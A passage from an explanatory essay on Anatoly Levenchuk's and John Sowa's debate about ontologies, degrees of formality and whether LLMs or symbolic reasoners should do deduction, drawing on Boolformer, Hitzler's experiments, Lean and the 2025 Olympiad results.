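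It is also unclear how much the cycle adds. An experienced pump engineer would probably have suspected the flow as soon as they read about the rattle. Ordinary modellers also draft, check and revise, so the cycle differs only in deliberately loosening types before anyone guesses. Researchers could test whether this step helps by giving two groups of engineers the same faulty model and the same LLM, and having one group revise the model directly while the other loosens the types first. They would then compare the hours each group spent and how well its new rules predicted faults that neither group had seen. Levenchuk reported no such comparison when he proposed the cycle.

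### Who runs the cycle

Levenchuk proposed three arrangements. A single large LLM could run the whole cycle if it had tools and a memory. Several LLMs could take different steps and work against each other, for example one proposing concepts and another attacking them. Or people could work through the steps interactively with an LLM, which he said was the usual arrangement in July 2023. He thought the other two were rare in industry because LLMs had shown "sparks of reasoning" only since March of that year.

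Levenchuk considered LLMs good at formalising, loosening types and producing guesses, and used their tendency to hallucinate as a source of new ideas. He didn't list finding contradictions among their strengths. Sowa (2025) similarly concluded in *Apple pulled the plug on AI hype* that LLMs are very good at generating hypotheses but symbolic methods have to evaluate them.

Formalising has since become a research field called autoformalization. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues write that the term used to mean translating mathematics for proof-checking software, and now also covers turning ordinary language into logic that a computer can verify. According to Wu, Huang and colleagues, a model that formalises mathematics has to know the formal language well enough to pick the right objects from it, and understand the informal statement well enough to preserve its meaning. The first requirement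 is harder to meet in a plant than in mathematics, because nobody has yet defined "operating fault". The second matters because a reasoner can detect that two formal statements conflict, but not that one of them misrepresents what the fitter meant.

### Informal at the top, formal at the bottom

Levenchuk set out how the forms might fit together in a talk on 8 November 2023, *Hybrid Reasoning, the Scope of Knowledge, and What Is Beyond Ontologies?* According to Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2024 Fall Series Broader thoughts* (2023), he proposed a cognitive architecture (a design for a thinking system) in which LLMs and knowledge graphs both help knowledge evolve. In this design, an ontology is any answer to the question "What is in the world?", at any degree of formality.

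His example was management training at Aisystant, where students learn the upper ontology from informal course texts. He described the aim as a fine-tuned LLM in the neural networks of the students' brains. The lower-level ontologies are written more formally, as data schemas, which specify what a database or knowledge graph may contain.

In ISO 15926 the upper types are formal too. Levenchuk's arrangement suits managers, who must apply general ideas such as "system" or "role" to situations that no database designer foresaw, while the contents of each database column must be defined exactly. The risk is that managers may not all mean the same thing by "role", which is the problem behind Smith's complaint about vague definitions.

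There is little evidence on how well the training works. In his 2023 paper, Levenchuk writes that several hundred people a week were learning to identify objects using the systems ontology, and Ontolog Forum's profile gives about 120 students a day. Both figures measure only attendance. To show that the courses improve students' work, the school would need something like before-and-after scores on unfamiliar cases, with a comparison group.

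### Why symbols must stay

A listener at the November talk asked Levenchuk what he meant by "quantum/digital memory". He answered that knowledge can accumulate only if people can copy it exactly. Evolution likewise relies on genes to carry the results of earlier steps, and an analogue form would introduce too many errors for this to work.

If each successive copy of an analogue recording adds an independent random error of typically 1%, some errors cancel out, so the typical total grows with the square root of the number of copies. It reaches 10% after 100 copies and 100%, as large as the original signal, after 10,000. Digital copying avoids this buildup by rounding each mark to the nearest permitted value. If the only values are 0 and 1 and the noise is typically 0.01, an error has to be fifty times the typical size to turn a 0 into a 1.

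The argument is sound. It is a good reason to write things down, because nobody can exactly copy the understanding in a student's head, but it is not a reason to prefer logic to prose. Letters are discrete, so a computer can copy an informal textbook as exactly as a set of axioms. It can also copy an LLM exactly, because it stores the network's weights as digital numbers.

An example in Levenchuk's 2023 paper provides a better argument for symbols. Engineers keep a product's design separate from the product, so they can replace the unsuccessful claw of a "techno-crab" without waiting for the whole crab to die. Similarly, they can repair a knowledge graph one triple at a time.

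### Guesses and operations

Levenchuk takes his test for an ontology from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific knowledge grows through guesses and attempts to refute them. People guess which objects are worth distinguishing and then criticise the guesses. They take the guesses that survive seriously and teach them to others, until problems in practice show that a guess was false. Levenchuk described this test in *Towards a Third-Generation Systems Ontology*, which he posted on his blog as ailev in November 2022, and repeated it in the 2023 paper.

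"P-101 is a pump" is such a guess. It works until a fitter takes the pump away for repair and P-101 stays on the drawings. The six-step cycle lacked this test, which a "bad batch" of seals would fail if seals from another batch leaked too. But the test is often hard to apply. When a project goes wrong, the fault may lie with the types, the data or the people who entered it, and Levenchuk doesn't explain how to tell which.

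The paper also proposes describing wholes by the operations that construct them, instead of by fixed classes and relations. A conventional ontology would list a casing, an impeller, a shaft and a seal as the parts of a pump. The same parts unassembled in a box would match that list, but they can't pump anything. A constructive description would record the operation that produces the pump, such as assembling the parts in a certain order.

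Levenchuk draws here on the philosopher Kit Fine, who treats building a set from its members as one such operation, and on category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things through the transformations between them. He adds that something physical has to carry out each operation. A fitter or robot assembles the pump, and a brain or computer builds the set.

The idea is promising for engineering, where people care how things are made, but in the paper it is still a research programme. Levenchuk leaves translating his systems ontology into category theory for later work. In the November 2022 forum thread *Towards the ontology of third generation systems approach*, the physicist Ravi Sharma said he could follow descriptions that hold at every scale in particle physics, but not their extension to life and society. Levenchuk replied that the breadth was intentional because he wanted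 to merge several partial ontologies into one.

### The 2026 formality scale

Levenchuk has since produced a more exact version of the spectrum as part of the *First Principles Framework (FPF)*, a large set of reasoning patterns for engineering, research and management that he wrote with the help of LLMs (Levenchuk, 2025). The July 2026 edition has the status "eternal alpha", meaning that people already use it while it continues to change (Levenchuk, 2026).

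FPF's *Unified Formality Characteristic F*, last updated in May 2026, defines ten steps from F0 to F9. A rule about P-101 might pass through five of them like this:

| Step | Form of expression | The rule for P-101 |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Unstructured prose | "Go easy on P-101 when the tank's low." |
| F3 | Controlled prose with one stable reading | "When T-7 is below 1 metre, keep the flow through P-101 at or below 40 m³ an hour." |
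| F4 | Explicit logical conditions | For every time t, if level(T-7, t) < 1, then flow(P-101, t) ≤ 40 |
| F5 | Something a computer can run | A simulation that calculates the flow at each tank level |
| F7 | Machine-checked proof | A proof that the valve controller always obeys the limit |

The scale measures only how strictly people have expressed something. If an engineer types 400 instead of 40, the rule is still F4, although it is now dangerous. A body of work can't rank higher than the least formal part that its main claim depends on. If the proof about the valve relies on a flow limit that somebody jotted down from memory, the whole argument is only as formal as that note.

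Levenchuk rejects a simple division into formal and informal. Böhne (2019) had already defined a degree of formality for mathematical proofs in a doctoral thesis at the University of Potsdam, and FPF extends the idea to specifications, policies and research claims.

The new scale has no step for neural networks or probabilities, both of which were on the 2023 spectrum. Its only machine-learning example is a recipe for training and evaluating a model, rather than the trained network itself. The recipe is F5 because a computer can run it.

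### Does "ontology" still exclude anything?

In July 2023 Levenchuk used the word ontology for modelling the world in general, including what an LLM learns. One of his examples was a website offering 1,501 LoRA models, small add-ons that teach an image generator to draw particular things, mostly anime characters. He said he could think of them as 1,501 domain-specific ontologies. In 2014 a project at the Ontology Summit built reference data for anime and manga by hand with the .15926 Editor. Even in that project, he argued, the neural networks in people's brains did the essential work of deciding which objects were of interest.

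Levenchuk has a point about where concepts come from. But if a LoRA image add-on counts as an ontology, so does a cat's knowledge of mice, and the word no longer distinguishes ontologies from other kinds of learning. Calling the add-on an ontology also conflicts with his 2023 paper, which requires people to pick out objects according to an explicit model. The six-step cycle needs an ontology for listing characters and checking for contradictions, and nobody can do either with a LoRA model. "World model" would be a better name for the broad idea, with "ontology" kept for the explicit part.

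His recent work moves in that direction. FPF's early text *Descriptive Ontologies vs. A Thinking-Oriented Architecture* contrasts upper ontologies such as Smith's Basic Formal Ontology, which are for answering "What is this?", with FPF, which is for deciding how to reason about a thing and why it matters. FPF Reference's *Thinking-Oriented Architecture, Not A Descriptive Upper Ontology* (2026) adds that FPF does not replace the ontologies of particular fields. In 2023 Levenchuk had extended "ontology" to cover nearly all modelling of the world, but by June 2026 he was using it for an inventory of what exists, which is close to how Smith would use the word.

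## Whether reasoning belongs inside the neural network

A person or program still has to draw conclusions from an inventory of what exists. For example, if the plant's records list the power that P-101 needs and the power of the pump installed there, someone or something has to compare the two to infer that the pump is too weak. In July 2023 Levenchuk and Sowa disagreed about how much of this reasoning a neural network can do.

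### Logic in control, or logic as a tool

Sowa distinguished three formal kinds of reasoning. Deduction derives what must follow from given statements, as with the underpowered pump. Induction generalises from cases. For example, P-101 has leaked ten times, always when T-7 was nearly empty, so it leaks when the tank is low. Abduction is guessing an explanation, such as too much flow. Sowa held that LLMs by themselves can only do induction, by analogy. He said that when one seems to deduce or guess, it has found a similar example in its vast memory, a method he called flaky and dangerous.

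He therefore wanted a logic engine in control. His company Permion extended Prolog, the rule language that Watson used, to work directly on the numerical contents of neural networks and reason about an LLM's output. He also pointed to Wolfram, whose software translates an LLM's output into a precise notation and then computes with it.

Levenchuk thought much of the reasoning had to happen inside the network, because designers rarely know in advance what a system will need to infer. Provers and computer algebra systems were useful tools for an LLM to call, but the system might have to infer something before it could choose one.

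Suppose a manager asks whether to order another seal for P-101. A calculation of the flow at low tank levels would help, but she doesn't mention flow. Before the system can call the calculator, it has to connect the leak, the rattle and the tank level in the fitter's note. A logic engine could do this only if somebody had already formalized the note and the relevant rules.

This is Levenchuk's best argument, and it applies to Sowa's design too. According to an abstract in Baclawski's *John Sowa and Arun Majumdar at the Ontology Summit* (2026), Permion uses LLM methods to translate between ordinary language and its formal graphs. Choosing the formal statement that captures the fitter's meaning is itself an inference. But the argument shows only that some informal inference has to come first. It doesn't show that the inference will be reliable, or that the network should also do the final deduction.

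Sowa thought Levenchuk had conceded the point by using LangChain for the Aisystant chatbot, because LangChain has another program control the LLM. But that program only fetches passages and decides when to call the LLM. It doesn't check whether the answer follows from the passages, which is what Sowa wanted a logic engine for. Levenchuk had already said that people could call an LLM from any language, including Prolog, and that the overall architecture mattered more.

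### What universal approximation guarantees

Levenchuk also argued from mathematics. He said that neural networks can approximate any function, including the functions that a reasoner or a Turing machine computes. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory.)

The usual theorem is narrower. It covers a continuous function f, roughly one without sudden jumps, on a closed and bounded domain K, such as all tank levels from 0 to 5 metres. For any permitted error ε > 0, some network g with one hidden layer satisfies

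|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K

The network adds up N simple units:

g(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here σ is a fixed curve, often S-shaped, and the other letters are adjustable numbers that shift, stretch and weight each copy of it. With enough copies, the sum can approximate f to any desired accuracy.

The guarantee applies only within K, so a network that is accurate up to 5 metres may be wildly wrong at 6. It also doesn't cover Turing machines, which can run for any length of time, because one pass through a network takes a fixed number of steps. An LLM can compute for longer if a program calls it repeatedly and stores its intermediate results, as Levenchuk recommended. But the loop and the memory then provide the extra power, and the theorem is no longer the reason to expect success.

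The theorem also guarantees only that suitable numbers exist. Training may not find them, and N may be enormous. Levenchuk acknowledged that computing budget was the main problem, but thought optical computers could solve it, citing an estimate that their advantage over digital processors could exceed 100,000 times. If a function of yes-or-no inputs has no pattern to exploit, each extra input doubles the number of cases to learn, so a 100,000-fold gain would allow for only sixteen more inputs (2¹⁶ is 65,536 and 2¹⁷ is 131,072). Networks succeed because most useful functions do have patterns, but the theorem doesn't identify which functions have them.

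*Deep deductive reasoning is a hard deep learning problem* (Hitzler, Rayan and colleagues, 2025) discusses the task of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. Under a widely held conjecture, no network can solve every such problem if its number of calculations grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. This is a weak argument for Sowa's side, because under much the same conjecture conventional solvers also become impossibly slow on the worst cases.

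### Davenport's objection

James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, replied to Levenchuk that it depends on how one defines the function. An extensional definition lists the output for every input, and a network can match such a list. But nobody has a list of the right move in every Go position, and computing one would be intractable. An intensional definition, such as "the best possible Go player", states a condition instead. It is easy to write down but gives a network no examples to match.

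Levenchuk fully agreed but said that people can still approximate. The best available approximation to a perfect Go player was once the champion Lee Sedol, then the program AlphaGo, and then AlphaZero. Levenchuk added that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same cat.

"Approximation" has a weaker sense in the reply than in the theorem. The theorem guarantees that a network exists within a chosen distance of the target, while nobody knows how far AlphaZero is from perfect play. The weaker kind of approximation is enough for Go, where a player only has to beat its opponents. It is less useful for deduction, because a single false step invalidates a proof.

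### Motors and aeroplanes

Levenchuk's second argument was that critics were judging networks in isolation, although nobody used them that way. Sowa had cited the LLMs' "horrible" arithmetic as evidence that they couldn't do even simple multi-step reasoning. Levenchuk replied that this was like saying motors can't fly. A motor can fly as part of an aeroplane, and a network can likewise gain abilities from other networks, memory, reasoners and ordinary code. He said these assembled systems could do abduction.

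Levenchuk was right that a customer should judge the whole system. But Sowa also wanted to build a whole system, and had written in the same exchange that LLMs plus Prolog were "fantastic", so the aeroplane comparison doesn't settle which part should do the deducing. Aircraft engineers also test motors separately, because they need to know how a motor fails before they attach it to a wing.

The argument resumed that October in another forum thread, Nadin's *consciousness* (2023). Sowa asked for one mission-critical application of LLMs, meaning one whose failure would cause a financial or human disaster, and said that only machine translation had truly succeeded. Idehen offered software support as a success that needs less precision. Levenchuk warned that LLMs were a "very fast moving target" and cited a new paper as evidence.

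### What Boolformer can do

The paper was *Boolformer* by d'Ascoli, Renard and colleagues (2023). Boolformer is a transformer (the type of network behind LLMs) that takes a truth table and writes a formula for it. Suppose an alarm depends on whether P-101 is running, whether T-7 is low and whether the outlet valve is restricting the flow. These three yes-or-no inputs have 2³ = 8 combinations, and the truth table lists whether the alarm sounds in each. From those eight rows, the network should produce a formula like "running AND low AND NOT restricted".

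The researchers trained Boolformer on randomly generated formulas and their tables. In most of the tests it wrote ten candidate formulas, which the researchers ranked by how well they fitted the data. Given a complete table of 1,024 rows, it found an exact formula for comparing two five-bit numbers, which takes ten inputs. It solved multiplication only up to six inputs, majority voting up to five, and parity (whether the number of yeses is odd) up to four. It typically failed to find an exact formula when one needed more than about 100 logical operations, although its answers were still mostly accurate.

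Boolformer also worked with incomplete and partly wrong data. On real classification problems it did about as well as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and one of its formulas identified poisonous mushrooms well. In modelling how genes switch each other on and off, it matched the best existing methods and took seconds, while they took up to an hour.

These results count against the idea that networks only look up answers, because each function of seven or more inputs typically appeared at most once in Boolformer's training. But they don't contradict Sowa's main claim. Finding a rule from cases is induction, which he said networks could do, and ordinary code, not Boolformer, applies the formula. Enlarging the network from 60 million to 450 million parameters made little or no difference, although Levenchuk had argued in July that reasoning skills emerge as networks grow.

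### Three ways to combine networks and logic

The two men's positions are easier to compare as designs:

| Design | Where the deduction happens | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network calls reasoner | In a prover or solver, when the LLM decides to use one | Handles questions nobody foresaw | The LLM may not call the tool, or may give it the wrong problem |
| Reasoner controls network | In a logic engine that uses the LLM as a subroutine | Can reject any result that breaks a rule | Somebody has to formalise the rules first |
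| Network imitates reasoner | In the network itself | Fast, and tolerant of messy data | No guarantee that a conclusion follows |

Sowa wanted the reasoner in control, whereas Levenchuk mainly endorsed a network that calls reasoners, and cited *Toolformer*, a paper on LLMs that teach themselves to use tools. He also took imitation seriously, describing a trade-off between running an algorithm inside a network and running it on an external machine. The external machine is better for the power check on P-101, because the rule is short, the data are exact and a mistake could be expensive. But there may be no formal rule for working out what "it rattles first" suggests.

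Not everything Levenchuk built or proposed is neurosymbolic by a strict definition. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count a system as neurosymbolic only if its learning or inference directly uses symbolic structures with well-defined semantics. The Aisystant chatbot would not qualify, because it passes ordinary prose to an LLM.

### Training networks to deduce

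Hitzler and colleagues tested the imitation design and reported failures. In one experiment they trained LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, on EL+, a simple logic for statements like "every centrifugal pump is a pump". They replaced all names with random numbers so that the networks had to learn the structure of the reasoning instead of relying on familiar words. The networks did only slightly better than guessing.

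They also trained a pointer network, which builds its output by selecting items from its input, on part of a set of about 16,000 small knowledge graphs. The network had to write out every triple that follows from a graph under RDFS, a basic web logic with 15 rules, and it got fewer than 10% of the triples right. An earlier study had seemed more promising, but it scored individual tokens instead of whole triples, and its scores depended heavily on the filler that made all inputs the same length.

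This counts against the argument from universal approximation, because the training failed even though a conventional reasoner can supply as many correct examples as needed. But the networks were small and old-fashioned compared with LLMs, and the experiments don't apply to a network that calls a reasoner.

Hitzler (2026), in *Some Advances in Neurosymbolic AI Related to Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*, presented a test of LLMs. Each model had to write formal definitions of terms such as "grandmother" from facts about several families. OpenAI's GPT-4o got all nine definitions right. When the researchers swapped the genders in the data, so that a "grandmother" was a male with a grandchild, GPT-4o got only five right, and the reasoning model o3-mini fell from nine to six. With feedback and fact-checking, GPT-4o recovered to seven and o3-mini to nine.

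The drop supports Sowa's suspicion that LLMs rely on their training text, and the recovery supports Levenchuk's point about assembled systems. Neither effect is strong evidence, because both come from nine definitions and models that are now well out of date. Hitzler's more durable proposal is to have a network suggest solutions and a conventional reasoner check them, because in logic checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it.

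### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians have since tested this arrangement on a large scale, mostly with Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) describes the language's small trusted kernel, the core program that checks proofs. The kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it doesn't matter how much guesswork went into finding the proof.

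Levenchuk seems to have noticed early what such systems could do. In *Trinity* (June 2025), Alex Shkotin credited him with finding Trinity, a system that translates entire mathematical papers into formal proofs. Trinity analyses its failed attempts, corrects its errors and extracts reusable results from long proofs. This is close to the formalise-and-repair part of Levenchuk's six-step cycle. Sowa replied that such systems were useful and improving but "very, very far from superintelligence". Even if he was right, that doesn't affect the case for a design in which a network does the creative work and a formal checker determines whether the result is accepted.

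The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest with six new problems, is a harder case for Sowa. According to lecture notes from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model reached gold-medal scores of 35 out of 42 with proofs written in ordinary language and graded by people. Another system, Seed-Prover, proved five of the six problems in Lean. The ordinary-language proofs are strong evidence that networks can carry out long deductions themselves.

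They also count against a claim by Arun Majumdar, Sowa's colleague at Permion, that LLMs are closed models, unable to create anything outside what people have put into them. He made it in a chat recorded in Ontolog Forum's *Broader thoughts* (2023). The contest's problems were new, so the models had no published solutions to copy. Even if they only recombined steps from earlier mathematics, human contestants do that too, and a definition of copying that included the models' proofs would also include theirs.

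The results fit Levenchuk's claim that much of the inference happens inside the network, but they don't support his argument from universal approximation, which would have been equally true if the models had failed. Sowa's concern about reliability also remains, since people had to grade the proofs written in ordinary language, while Lean could check Seed-Prover's.

De Moura also reports that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. This comes close to the mission-critical software Sowa had asked for.

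Conventional provers still had successes. In the Equational Theories Project, people and programs settled all 22,028,942 possible implications among 4,694 algebraic laws by April 2025. In Gadgil's *Discussion* thread (2026), Shreyas Srinivas, who took part in the project, recalled that modern AI had been "next to useless" while conventional provers excelled. Such a project suits these provers because its millions of questions are already in formal terms. AI has improved greatly since then, but there is little reason to use an LLM where a fast, exact program already works.

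### Sowa's position in 2026

By mid-2026 Sowa had changed his emphasis a little. In the first abstract in Baclawski's announcement, for a talk on 3 June 2026, he describes reasoning as a repeated cycle of abduction, deduction, evaluation and induction. He accepts that LLMs can often produce good guesses. He also claims that they can't deduce or evaluate unless they find a similar cycle on the web, which is hard to maintain given the Olympiad results.

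The replacement abstract Sowa sent a day later, *Neurosymbolic AI to check and verify LLMs*, is more defensible. He argues that many applications in science, engineering and finance need guaranteed precision, so even 99.9% accuracy would be a disaster. A bank that handled a million payments at that rate would get a thousand wrong. In March he had written, in the chat logged in Ontolog Forum's *Ontologies and AI* (2026), that a system must be completely accurate or admit that it has failed.

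He proposed to meet this standard with Large Graph Models, which would include LLMs as a special case and express knowledge in conceptual graphs, a diagram-like form of logic. He said on the day of the talk that only slides and scattered notes were available, so outsiders had little to test. His older evidence doesn't meet the standard either. In July 2023 he boasted that his previous company's system got 96% of entries right in a 2010 comparison, against 73% for the runner-up.

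Lean meets Sowa's standard because it either accepts a proof or rejects it. But somebody must first state the problem formally, and a plant's problems are rarely stated that way to begin with. Sowa and Majumdar said in 2023 that Permion's results were guaranteed to be consistent with the ontology for each project. That guarantee doesn't cover mistranslation. If an LLM misreads a flow limit, the logic engine may reason correctly from the wrong number.
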